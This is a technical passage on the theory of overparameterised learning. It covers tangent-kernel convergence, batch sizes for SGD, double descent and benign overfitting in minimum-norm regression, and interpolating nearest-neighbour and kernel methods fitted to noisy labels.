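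PL* can fail at some points. In the a × b × x model, K is the single number a² + b², which is zero only at (0, 0). Gradient descent that starts there stays there, although the loss is ½. With p parameters and n examples, the weights at which K has a zero eigenvalue typically form a set of dimension n − 1, a tiny part of weight space if p is much larger than n. With fewer parameters than examples, K has a zero eigenvalue everywhere, so PL* must fail for some sets of labels.

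### Why width keeps the kernel nearly constant

For a very wide network with random starting weights, the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive at the start unless the training data are degenerate, for example because two inputs are identical. It must also stay positive during training, which the large width ensures by limiting how much K can change.

Belkin illustrates this with a network that has one input x and N hidden units:

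f(x) = (1/√N) × (v₁α(w₁x) + … + v_Nα(w_Nx)).

Here α is a smooth function, each output weight v is fixed at +1 or −1, and training adjusts the weights w. To change the prediction by about 1, each w needs to move by only about 1/√N, because each unit then changes the output by about 1/N and the N changes add up to about 1. The curvature of α contributes much less. Each unit's second-order effect is about (1/√N) × (1/√N)², so all N units together contribute about 1/√N. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01, and the network's response differs from a linear one by about 1%. The gradients, and with them the tangent kernel K, change by a similar proportion. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that the kernel becomes constant in the limit of infinite width. Theorists use the term "lazy regime" for training in which the kernel barely changes.

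K stays constant only if the weights move little, and the weights move little only if K stays well behaved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how the proofs avoid circular reasoning. They assume that K has been stable so far, which limits how far the weights can have moved. In a wide enough network, any movement within that limit changes K by less than the assumption allows, so the assumption continues to hold.

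These proofs require very wide networks. In Liu and colleagues' theorem for a network with H hidden layers, the required width grows in proportion to n and to the ball's radius raised to the power 6H + 2. With three hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the required width by about a million. This width is sufficient for the proof, but real networks may need far less.

A nearly constant kernel K is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. If a network applies a nonlinear function to its final output, K changes during training however wide the network is, but PL* still holds if the slope of that function stays away from zero. The guarantee of convergence to zero loss does not apply to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy reaches zero only at infinite weights, so, as Belkin notes, training on it eventually leaves any ball of fixed size.

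### How many parameters are enough

Exact fits can be easy to construct without training. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, construct one for networks in which no layer is wider than the one before. The training inputs must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many input coordinates as examples. The first layer fits the labels by linear regression and adds a constant so that no value is negative. The ReLUs leave these values unchanged, the later layers copy them, and the output layer subtracts the constant.

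Montanari and Zhong (2022) consider much larger training sets in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*. They study the linearised form of a network with d inputs and one layer of N hidden units, in which training adjusts only the Nd first-layer weights. Fitting n labels then means solving n linear equations in Nd unknowns, which is impossible for arbitrary labels if Nd is smaller than n. They prove that slightly more weights than labels are enough. If the inputs are random points on a sphere and Nd exceeds n by a factor of some power of log(Nd), with high probability the smallest eigenvalue of K stays away from zero and the model can fit any labels exactly. For ReLU units and a training set between about d and d² in size, this eigenvalue is close to ¼, while the diagonal entries of K are about ½.

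In simulations with 20 inputs, the training error dropped sharply to zero as the number of hidden units times the number of inputs (Nd) passed the number of training examples (n), so fitting 4,000 examples takes about 200 hidden units. Gradient descent efficiently solves the equations that require the network to fit every example.

### Random batches and a constant learning rate

In classical theory, SGD converges only if its learning rate shrinks during training. Suppose a model with one weight w has to predict 1 for one example and −1 for another, though both have the input 1. The best weight is 0, where the two gradients cancel but neither is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one random example per step, w keeps fluctuating around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

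When a network fits the training data exactly, each example's gradient is zero, because it is the example's error multiplied by the gradient of its prediction. The randomness from choosing a batch therefore shrinks as the errors shrink. Belkin calls this automatic variance reduction, and it lets SGD converge exponentially fast with a constant learning rate. Stefan Kaczmarz described a method of this kind for linear equations in 1937.

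Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, worked out how the best learning rate depends on the batch size m. For a linear model with an exact fit, let β be the largest squared length of any input, and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' average outer product, which is the sharpness of the average loss. Their basic guarantee uses the learning rate

η = m / (β + λ₁(m − 1)).

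The optimal step size for a single example is 1/β. It grows almost in proportion to the batch size m at first, then levels off near 1/λ₁. The critical batch size, m* = β/λ₁ + 1, separates these two regimes. Doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps below m*, but larger batches bring little benefit above it.

For example, if β = 1 and λ₁ = 0.1, the critical batch size is 11. The learning rate is 1 for single examples, 5.5 for batches of 11, and almost 10 for the full training set. With a million examples, a full-batch step takes about 90,000 times as much computation as a step on 11 examples but makes less than twice the progress. The critical batch size depends on how much the inputs overlap. If they all point in nearly the same direction, λ₁ is close to β and the critical batch size is about 2, since further examples mostly repeat the same information.

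Ma and colleagues tested the theory on kernel machines, which are linear models on a fixed set of features, using 10,000 examples of handwritten digits or speech. As predicted, SGD at the critical batch size m* needed at most four times as many steps as full gradient descent. Doubling the predicted learning rate consistently made training diverge. Training on one example at a time took the least computation overall, but batches up to m* were nearly as efficient and are easier to process in parallel.

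The theory is weaker for neural networks than for convex problems. Liu and colleagues prove that SGD converges under the PL* condition, but the learning rate their proof allows shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of examples. Belkin thinks such bounds are not tight and that networks in practice behave much like the convex case. Practitioners often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Ma and colleagues show that this is the right rule for batch sizes below m*, assuming that early training has already brought the network close to an exact fit.

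### Networks that learn features

The main objection to this theory is that a network with a frozen kernel does not learn features, meaning its hidden layers never adapt their representation of the input to the data. It behaves like a linear model on features fixed by its random starting weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that, in this limit, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects what it learns.

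This can increase error on new data. Montanari and Zhong show that their model fits the training labels exactly but predicts about as well as a polynomial fit with a penalty on large coefficients. The degree of that polynomial depends on the amount of data. With d inputs, between d² and d³ examples allow only degree two, however wide the network is. In one simulation, a fifth of the target's variance came from a term of degree four. By the same rule, a model with 20 inputs would need well over 160,000 examples to learn that term. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar disadvantage in judging whether two symbols are the same. Networks that adapted their features reached the best possible accuracy once they had seen enough symbols, while lazy networks relied on statistical associations and needed much more data.

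Practical networks often leave the lazy regime. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, measured the tangent kernel of standard image classifiers during training. In their main experiment, it changed rapidly for about 2,000 steps, then kept changing within a narrower range. They also trained a network normally up to a chosen step and froze its kernel for the rest of the 10,000 steps. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they froze it, so the slow changes late in training were useful too. In another case, the kernel kept changing without two distinct phases.

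How much a network improves on its tangent kernel depends on the task and the amount of data. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with their tangent kernels. On artificial functions that depend on a few hidden features, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernels' once they had about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide convolutional network did about as well as its kernel until the training set reached about 10,000 images.

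The same experiments show that a changing kernel does not by itself explain good predictions. When Göring and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its kernel changed by a similar amount with true and shuffled labels. On one family of artificial functions, the kernel did change more with true labels when there was enough data, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and barely affected the test error. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) questions the other half of the objection. It argues that even lazy networks have meaningful features that evolve during training, if features are defined as something other than the activity of individual hidden units.

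The regime a network trains in depends on the scale of its starting weights and the learning rate as well as its width, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives the boundary between regimes for a simplified model. Under some scalings of the model's parameters, the tangent kernel stays constant as the model grows, and under others it changes as fast as the loss.

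Feature learning is a bigger problem for the theory's account of test error than for its account of training. PL* allows K to change as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays positive, so a network can learn features and still converge to an exact fit. But nobody has proved that the eigenvalue stays positive in networks of practical size at the learning rates people use. The kernel at the end of training may be more informative about predictions on new data than the kernel at the start. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) takes this approach. Its bounds depend on how compressible the trained network's gradients are, and they require neither infinite width nor small weight changes.

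## Linear regression with more parameters than data points

In linear regression, theorists can calculate which exact fit to the training data gradient descent reaches and how well that fit predicts new data. A very wide network with a nearly constant tangent kernel resembles linear regression.

The model predicts w₁x₁ + … + w_p x_p from p features, and each of the n training labels equals the prediction of some true weights w* plus noise of variance σ². An exact fit means zero squared training loss. The excess error is the expected squared error on new data minus the unavoidable σ².

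### Which exact fit gradient descent reaches

Let the matrix X have the training inputs as its rows, and let y be the list of labels. Gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors repeats the step

w ← w + η Xᵀ(y − Xw).

The added term is a weighted sum of the training inputs, with the current errors as the weights. If w starts at zero, it therefore never leaves the span of the training inputs. When p exceeds n and the inputs are linearly independent, this span contains exactly one exact fit:

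w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Any other exact fit makes the same predictions on the training inputs, so it differs from this one by a vector at right angles to all of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the other fit must be longer, so gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution.

The learning rate does not affect this result as long as training converges. The loss has the same matrix of second derivatives, XᵀX, whatever the weights are, so all exact fits are equally sharp. A large learning rate can rule out some exact fits in the a × b × x model of the first section, but not here. The starting point still matters, as in the first section's two-weight example, because training does not change any part of the starting weights at right angles to the data.

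The learning rate also matters if training stops early. In a direction where XᵀX has eigenvalue μ, gradient descent from zero completes a fraction 1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ of the fit after t steps, which is close to 1 when ηtμ is large and close to 0 when it is small. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty κ‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors, completes a fraction μ/(μ + κ). Stopping after t steps therefore resembles ridge regression with κ of about 1/(ηt). As κ shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm solution, also called "ridgeless" regression.

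### The error for uncorrelated features

One of the authors of the textbook that warned against zero training error, Trevor Hastie, later worked out what the minimum-norm fit costs. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let n and p grow together with a fixed ratio γ = p/n. In the simplest case, the features are independent of one another and have variance 1. If r² is the squared length of the true weights, the excess error approaches

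σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

Below γ = 1 there are fewer parameters than examples, so the least-squares fit is unique and correct on average, and all the excess error comes from noise. Above γ = 1, the first term is the error from the part of the signal that the fit misses. The fit lies in the n-dimensional span of the training inputs, and this random subspace contains on average only a share n/p of the squared length of the true coefficient vector, so the fit misses the remaining share, 1 − 1/γ. The second term is the error from fitting noise.

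The table gives the excess errors for r² = 5 and σ² = 1. The last column is for ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

| γ = p/n | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Total | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.81 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The peak at γ = 1 arises because the model has just enough parameters to fit every label. Suppose two examples have the nearly identical inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the true weights are (1, 1), so the correct labels are 2 and 2.1. If noise raises the second label to 2.2, the only exact fit is (0, 2), so an error of 0.1 in one label moves both weights by 1. If we add a third feature that is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, the examples become easier to distinguish, and the same label error changes no weight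 in the minimum-norm fit by more than 0.05.

More features generally allow a shorter weight vector to fit the same labels. In the table's setting, the squared length of the fitted weights is about 14.5 at γ = 1.1 and 0.6 at γ = 10, compared with 5 for the true weights. At γ = 10, both the noise and the signal have little effect on the fit.

The error therefore falls twice, a pattern called double descent, which a later section covers for neural networks. Here, the lowest excess error above γ = 1 is about 3.5, at γ = 1.81, whereas the error is only 1 at γ = 0.5 and lower still at smaller ratios. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 5, and the minimum-norm fit is worse for every γ between 5/6 and 5/4. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (r² ≤ σ²), no overparameterised fit beats predicting zero.

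Because the formula holds the signal strength r² fixed, it also applies to one model trained on increasing amounts of data. With 1,810 features, the excess error is about 3.5 for 1,000 examples, 10.5 for 1,645 and 1 for 3,620. The error rises at first because adding examples brings the model closer to the interpolation threshold.

Hastie and colleagues prove that for uncorrelated features, ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower excess error than the minimum-norm fit at every γ. The table's last column has no peak. When the data set is large, leave-one-out cross-validation finds the best penalty by predicting each example from a fit to the others.

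### When the larger model wins

In the example above, the small model performs better because it already has access to the whole signal. In practice, a model with few features usually lacks some that matter. Hastie and colleagues let the labels depend on features that the model does not have, which then act as extra noise. In their setup, adding features reduces the part of the signal that the model cannot express, and if this part shrinks fast enough, the lowest error overall lies above γ = 1. The error still rises again when γ is very large, because the minimum-norm fit spreads the signal over too many weights.

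In their other example, every feature is a noisy reading of a small number of hidden variables, and the labels depend on those variables. Each new feature adds information about the same few variables, much as an extra thermometer improves an estimate of one temperature. For natural choices of the model's settings, the error keeps falling after the peak and is lowest as γ tends to infinity. At large γ the best ridge penalty in this example is zero, so adding a penalty would not improve on an exact fit to the noisy labels.

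These cases differ in how the variance of the inputs is distributed. Uncorrelated features of equal variance vary equally in all p directions, so the directions that carry the signal have no more variance than the others. With hidden variables, the inputs vary strongly in a few directions that carry the signal and weakly in all the others.

### How weak directions absorb noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined which distributions of variance make an exact fit to noisy labels harmless. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, that is, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain after the k strongest:

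r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If m directions remain and all have equal variance, both ranks are m. Unequal variances lower both. For one direction of variance 1 and a hundred of variance 0.01, r₀ is 2 and R₀ is about 4, although there are 101 directions. R_k always lies between r_k and r_k².

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. Leaving out constants, and assuming that r₀ is below n, the excess error of the minimum-norm fit is with high probability at most

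‖w*‖² λ₁ √(r₀/n) + σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The second part is also a lower bound, up to constants, on the expected excess error. If k* exceeds some constant fraction of n, the excess error stays above a constant multiple of σ² however much data there is.

An example with 1,000 training inputs shows where the two noise terms come from. The inputs have 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.001. The minimum-norm fit depends on XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between the training inputs. This matrix is the sum of a part from the strong directions and a part from the weak ones. In the weak part, each input's inner product with itself is about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100. The inner product of two different inputs is a sum of 100,000 terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the sum typically has a size of about 0.3. The weak part is therefore close to 100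 times the identity matrix, with eigenvalues between about 80 and 120.

Ridge regression on the 10 strong directions alone, with a penalty of 100, would add exactly 100 times the identity to the strong part. The minimum-norm fit therefore gives the strong directions nearly the same weights as ridge regression does, without an explicit penalty, because the total variance of the weak directions acts as the penalty.

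The fit multiplies the weights on the strong directions by about 1,000/(1,000 + 100) = 0.91, which loses less than 1% of the signal. The first term of the bound is much looser than this. Estimating 10 weights from 1,000 noisy examples adds about k*/n = 1% of σ². The weak directions fit the residuals of the ridge fit, including nearly all the noise. A new input has almost no overlap with the weights that fit this noise, so they add only about n/R_{k*} = 1,000/100,000, another 1% of σ². The fit reproduces every noisy label and has an excess error of about 2% of σ² plus the small loss of signal. If all 100,010 directions had equal variance, γ would be about 100 and the fit would lose 99% of the signal.

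The variances can also decay smoothly. Suppose λ_k = e^(−k) + 1/n² for the first n² directions, so the variances fall rapidly and then level off at a floor of 1/n². With 1,000 examples, the floor contributes a total variance of 1 across a million directions. The strong part ends after about 7 directions and R_{k*} is about 900,000, so the noise terms add up to roughly 0.8% of σ². The excess error tends to zero as n grows, so the overfitting is benign.

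Without the floor, λ_k = e^(−k) fails the conditions. The remaining variance is always 1.6 times the next eigenvalue, so r_k is 1.6 for every k and never reaches n. There is no large group of similar weak directions to absorb the label noise, so it ends up in directions that matter for prediction. Adding a little independent noise to every feature changes the overfitting from harmful to harmless.

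The conditions are much harder to meet when the inputs have infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution. With λ_k = 1/k², r_k is about k, so k* is at least of order n and the overfitting is never benign. Bartlett and colleagues show that among variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, which makes the sum of the variances only just finite. Even then, the noise terms can shrink very slowly. For α = 1 and β = 2, they shrink like 1/ln n, which is still about 0.07 for a million examples. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is typical of spaces whose dimension is finite but much larger than the number of examples.

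The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, even very wide ones. The eigenvalues of the tangent kernel can decay slowly, as benign overfitting requires, but the proof assumes that the inputs are linear combinations of independent random variables. A network's gradients all depend on the same few inputs, so they do not satisfy this assumption.

### Aliases and the minimum cost of an exact fit

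*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower bound on the excess error of any exact fit, even one chosen by someone who knows the true weights w*. An exact fit must reproduce the noise in the training labels, so its weights w must satisfy X(w − w*) = noise. For Gaussian features, the smallest excess error this allows is about σ²n/p when p is much larger than n. With ten times as many features as examples, every exact fit therefore has an excess error of at least about σ²/10. Overfitting can be benign only if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples.

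Aliasing, an effect from signal processing, helps explain how the minimum-norm fit handles noise and signal. Suppose the features are waves of different frequencies and the 10 training inputs are evenly spaced along an interval. A wave that completes 10 full cycles over the interval has the same value at all 10 points, as does one that completes 20, 30 or any other multiple of 10. With 100 frequencies, each of the 10 lowest has nine aliases, which are higher frequencies that match it at every training point.

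The minimum-norm fit divides each pattern in the labels equally among the ten waves that could have produced it. This cuts the error from noise to a tenth, because ten coefficients of 0.1 have a sum of squares of 0.1, while a single coefficient of 1 has a square of 1. But the fit also divides the signal. If the true function is the constant 1, the fit gives a coefficient of 0.1 to the constant and to each of nine rapidly oscillating waves. It is correct at all 10 training points but wrong almost everywhere between them, with a squared error of 0.9. Muthukumar and colleagues call this "bleeding" of the signal.

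Scaling the features can prevent it. Suppose the constant feature is multiplied by 10, giving it 100 times the variance of each alias. The fit then gives the constant 100/109, or 92%, of the signal, and the squared error falls from 0.9 to below 0.01. The fit also keeps most of the noise that looks constant, but it still spreads the noise in the other nine patterns over their aliases. In total, the noise adds about 0.17σ² to the error, compared with 0.1σ² with equal variances. This is the trade-off that the two effective ranks describe for random inputs. The scaling must favour the right feature before training starts, because the minimum-norm rule cannot identify the true alias from the labels.

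Muthukumar and colleagues also reinterpret ridge regression as an exact fit with extra features. They add one artificial feature for each training example, with a fixed value for that example and zero for every other input. The minimum-norm exact fit on the enlarged set of features gives the original features exactly their ridge weights, and the artificial features absorb the remaining errors. Many weak directions absorb errors in nearly the same way, but they are not zero on new inputs, which produces the term n/R_{k*}. A well-chosen ridge penalty can improve on an exact fit with the original features alone because the artificial features absorb noise without affecting new predictions.

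Another way to protect the signal is to prefer sparse weights, which use few features. Basis pursuit, for example, selects the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. If only a few features matter, it usually preserves their weights, but it handles noise poorly because it fits the noise with about n features instead of spreading it over all p. In experiments on pure noise, the error of such methods barely fell as the number of features grew. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore first estimate the signal with a sparse method and then fit the remaining errors with the minimum-norm solution. The combined fit is exact, and its excess error has the smallest possible order of magnitude for an exact fit.

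### Other norms and other data

Gradient descent favours a small sum of squared weights, but other training methods do not. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, is known to favour solutions in which the largest weight is small in some settings. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study exact fits that minimise

(|w₁|^a + … + |w_p|^a)^(1/a).

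The exponent a = 2 gives the ordinary length of the weight vector, a = 1 the sum of absolute weights, and a = ∞ the largest absolute weight. Earlier results for exponents other than 2 relied mostly on Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir assume only that the features are independent and that their extreme values are about as rare as those of a Gaussian.

Suppose a fixed number of strong features carries the signal and m weak ones have variance s² each. For a > 1, they prove that overfitting is benign, up to logarithmic factors, if

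s²m^b ≪ n ≪ m^min(b,1), where b = 2 − 2/a.

The left inequality keeps the weak features from absorbing the signal, and the right one lets them absorb the noise. In the earlier example, with 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.001, the exponent a = 2 gives 100 ≪ 1,000 ≪ 100,000, so both hold. For a = ∞, the left-hand side is 10 million, and the left inequality fails badly. This norm depends only on the largest weight, so the fit can weight all 100,000 weak features as heavily as the strong ones without increasing the norm. For a single strong feature with a true weight of 1 and σ² = 1, Barzilai and Shamir's approximation gives a fitted weight of about 0.02. The weak features would need a variance of around 10⁻⁸ for the fit to preserve the signal under this norm. For a = 1.5, the right-hand side is only about 2,150, which is barely large enough for the weak features to absorb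 the noise. Overfitting the same data can therefore be benign with gradient descent and harmful with a method that favours another norm.

For a = 1, b is zero and the condition can never hold. Barzilai and Shamir show that the exact fit can actually fail to be benign in this case, depending on the distribution of the inputs. With Gaussian inputs, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights is benign under suitable conditions, and its excess error falls like σ²/ln(p/n). They replace the Gaussian features with features that equal a positive value or its negative with equal probability, and set the true weights to zero, so the labels are pure noise. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess error is then at least σ² ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, a bound that grows without limit as the data set grows.

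Their construction has so many features that every possible pattern of signs over the n examples appears among them. The size of the weights that the weak features need to fit a set of errors then depends only on the largest error. The strong feature therefore gets the weight that makes the largest error as small as possible, and a few extreme labels determine that weight. With Gaussian inputs, the size of the weights needed on the weak features depends on the sum of squared errors, so all the examples contribute and the noise averages out.

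The construction needs more than 2n × 2ⁿ features, which is about 42 million for only 20 examples, so it is more a warning about proofs that assume Gaussian inputs than a model of real data. But Barzilai and Shamir give a milder illustration with 75 examples and 2,000 features, all waves computed from a single number. In that example, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights is visibly worse than those for a = 2 and a = ∞.

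*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) gives positive results for all exponents strictly between 1 and infinity, under weaker assumptions about extreme values. When the exponent a is at most 2, the noise needs only a finite fourth moment (the average of its fourth power is finite), and the features need slightly more than 2a/(a − 1) finite moments. That is just over 4 for a = 2 but more than 22 for a = 1.1, so the condition on the features becomes stricter as the norm approaches the sum of absolute weights.

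Mirror descent applies the gradient step to a transformed version of the weights, then transforms the result back. When training starts from zero, the transformed weights stay in the span of the training inputs, as the weights themselves do in ordinary gradient descent. With a suitable transformation, training ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm of the chosen kind.

Adamczak and colleagues split the features into a group that estimates the signal and a weaker group that absorbs noise. On the first group, the exact fit behaves like regression with an explicit penalty, as it does for a = 2. Any signal in the second group is lost, so their conditions require the true weights on these features to contribute almost nothing to the labels. For a = 2, earlier work had already shown that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient.

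The norm that best suits the signal is not always the best one to minimise when fitting the data exactly. Adamczak and colleagues cite a result by Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues for Gaussian features, only one of which affects the labels. Minimising the sum of absolute weights suits such a sparse signal, but with n examples and n² features, the excess error falls only like σ²/ln n. Raising each absolute weight to a power slightly above 1 before summing gives roughly σ²/n. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 0.001σ² instead of 0.14σ². This method still finds the one useful feature, and it spreads the noise over many more of the others.

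## Nearest neighbours and kernel machines that fit noisy labels

The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which statisticians had long before deep learning, gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Each training input is its own closest example, so the rule fits the training data exactly, including any wrong labels. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with two classes and unlimited data, the rule's error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error rate any rule can achieve.

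Label noise affects the nearest-neighbour rule twice, through the stored label and through the new one. With enough data, the nearest example is so close to the new input that both have the same correct label. If chance flips each label with probability R, the prediction disagrees with the new label when exactly one of the two has flipped, which has probability 2R(1 − R). With 10% label noise, the error is 18%, while the best possible error is 10%. This formula is an upper bound because the error can be lower when the noise is uneven. For example, if a fifth of the inputs have coin-toss labels and the rest have no noise, the best possible error R is still 10%, but the rule's error is also only 10%. In regression with noise of variance σ², the squared error approaches 2σ².

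Averaging the labels of the k nearest examples reduces the error caused by training noise to σ²/k. The total error approaches the best possible if k grows slowly enough with the data set, but the average no longer reproduces each training label.

### Training inputs and new inputs

The neighbour rules and kernel machines in this section predict a weighted sum of the training labels, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, with weights that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Independent label noise with variance σ² therefore adds σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) to the expected squared error. At a training input, an exact fit must give that example's own label a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, so every exact fit has an expected error of 2σ² on fresh labels there, as Shalizi calculated in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*. At new inputs the weights need not concentrate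 on one label, so the errors of exact fits can differ.

Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that this difference explains much of the conflict with the textbooks, because statisticians developed many of their intuitions for new labels at the training inputs. In that setting, interpolating noisy labels can never be benign, and test error cannot fall a second time as a model grows past the interpolation threshold. In a linear regression with 100 examples, Curth found that the error at the training inputs stayed constant once the model had 100 features, while the error at new inputs peaked at 100 features and then fell.

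The bias-variance trade-off can fail at new inputs. Curth averaged the labels of the k nearest neighbours, using 100 examples with five features. At the training inputs, a larger k raised the bias and lowered the variance, as textbooks describe. At new inputs, both bias and variance fell as k rose from 1 towards 10. A new input usually has neighbours on several sides, and their average position can be closer to it than the nearest neighbour is.

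New inputs sometimes match training inputs exactly. If medical records reduce age and blood pressure to a few categories, for example, a new patient may have the same record as a training patient. A model that fits the training labels exactly then predicts the old patient's label, including any noise in it.

### Exact fits that confine the noise

Simplicial interpolation divides the space between the training inputs into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a training input at every corner. Inside each one, it predicts with the linear function that matches the labels at the corners. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved that, with unlimited data from a uniform distribution, the excess error in regression is at most 2σ²/(d + 2), where d is the number of input dimensions and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Each prediction is a weighted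 average of d + 1 corner labels, and 2/(d + 2) is the average sum of the squared weights. The bound is two thirds of σ² in one dimension and 2% of σ² in 98 dimensions.

Suppose there are two classes and one corner has the wrong label. In d dimensions, the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies about 1/d of the region. The linear fit misclassifies only the part where that corner has more than half the weight, which is 1/2ᵈ of the region. In ten dimensions, these shares are about a tenth for the nearest-neighbour rule and a thousandth for the linear fit.

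These results assume that the triangles are tiny, which takes a lot of data in high dimensions. With n examples in d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many examples.

Singular weights can remove the extra error caused by fitting noisy labels, even in one dimension. The prediction is a weighted average of the labels within a distance h of the new input, where an example at distance r has weight (r/h)^(−a). The weight grows without limit as r shrinks to zero, so the prediction approaches a training example's label as the new input approaches that example.

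With 1,000 examples spread evenly over an interval of length 1, h = 0.1 and a = ¼, about 200 examples are in range, and their weights add up to about 267. An example outweighs all the others combined only when the query point is within about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of it. Almost everywhere else, the prediction averages many labels, and the training noise adds about 0.56% of σ² to the error, compared with 0.5% for a plain average of 200 labels. The exponent a must be below d/2, because otherwise the average squared weight is infinite.

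In *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) proved that if the true function changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power β, with β at most 1, this method's excess error falls like n^(−2β/(2β + d)). No method can improve on this rate for all such functions. With 1,000 examples, d = 1 and β = 1, the rate gives 0.01, ignoring constants. They proved the same rate for smoother functions, with β up to 2, if the density of the inputs is also smooth. *Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2018) adds that giving closer neighbours more weight leads to lower bias than averaging the same k labels equally.

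### Kernel machines trained on corrupted labels

Neighbour rules involve no training, so they leave open whether methods that minimise a loss can fit noise as cheaply. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, tested kernel machines, which predict

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x).

The kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−r²/2s²) and the Laplace kernel is exp(−r/s), where r is the distance between the inputs and s sets the width. An exact fit requires solving n linear equations for the n coefficients α. The solution is the minimum-norm fit of a linear model on the kernel's features, which are usually infinite in number.

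They used six real data sets and two artificial ones. The table shows the test error, in per cent, after training on 15,000 examples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the noisy version, a random digit replaced the label of 10% of the examples. One in ten of these random digits matches the original label by chance, so 9% of the labels were wrong. The last column gives the calculated error that each method would have on noisy test labels if it predicted as well as it did after training on clean labels.

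| Method | Fits every training label | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Expected from noisy test labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace kernel | yes | 2.39 | 11.41 | 11.2 |
| Gaussian kernel | yes | 2.07 | 12.16 | 10.9 |
| One nearest neighbour | yes | 4.60 | 21.21 | 13.1 |
| Five nearest neighbours | no | 4.32 | 13.06 | 12.9 |

Fitting the wrong labels lowered the Laplace kernel's test accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, the Gaussian kernel's by 1.3 and the nearest-neighbour rule's by 8. Even when the experimenters randomised 80% of the labels, the kernel machines predicted well above chance. Stopping training early brought little or no benefit.

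The standard error bounds for kernels grow with the norm of the fitted function. Belkin and colleagues proved that with noisy labels and a Gaussian kernel, the norm of any function that fits the labels with a fixed margin grows at least like exp(B n^(1/d)), where n is the number of training points, d is the input dimension and B is a constant. These bounds therefore diverge as the data set grows. On an artificial two-class problem, adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about 1%, close to the lowest possible.

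How easily a kernel fit noise did not determine how well it predicted. The Laplace kernel needed 4 passes through MNIST to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, much like the networks of Zhang and colleagues. The Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873. The two kernels nevertheless had similar test errors on most data sets.

A kernel machine has a single layer of fixed features and a convex loss. Solving the linear equations directly, without gradient steps or a learning rate, gave nearly the same test error. Depth, non-convexity and the randomness of SGD are therefore not necessary for a model to fit noisy labels and still predict well, though they may still be needed for good features. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the Laplace machine had a test error of 48.75%, while Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had about 14% on the colour images.

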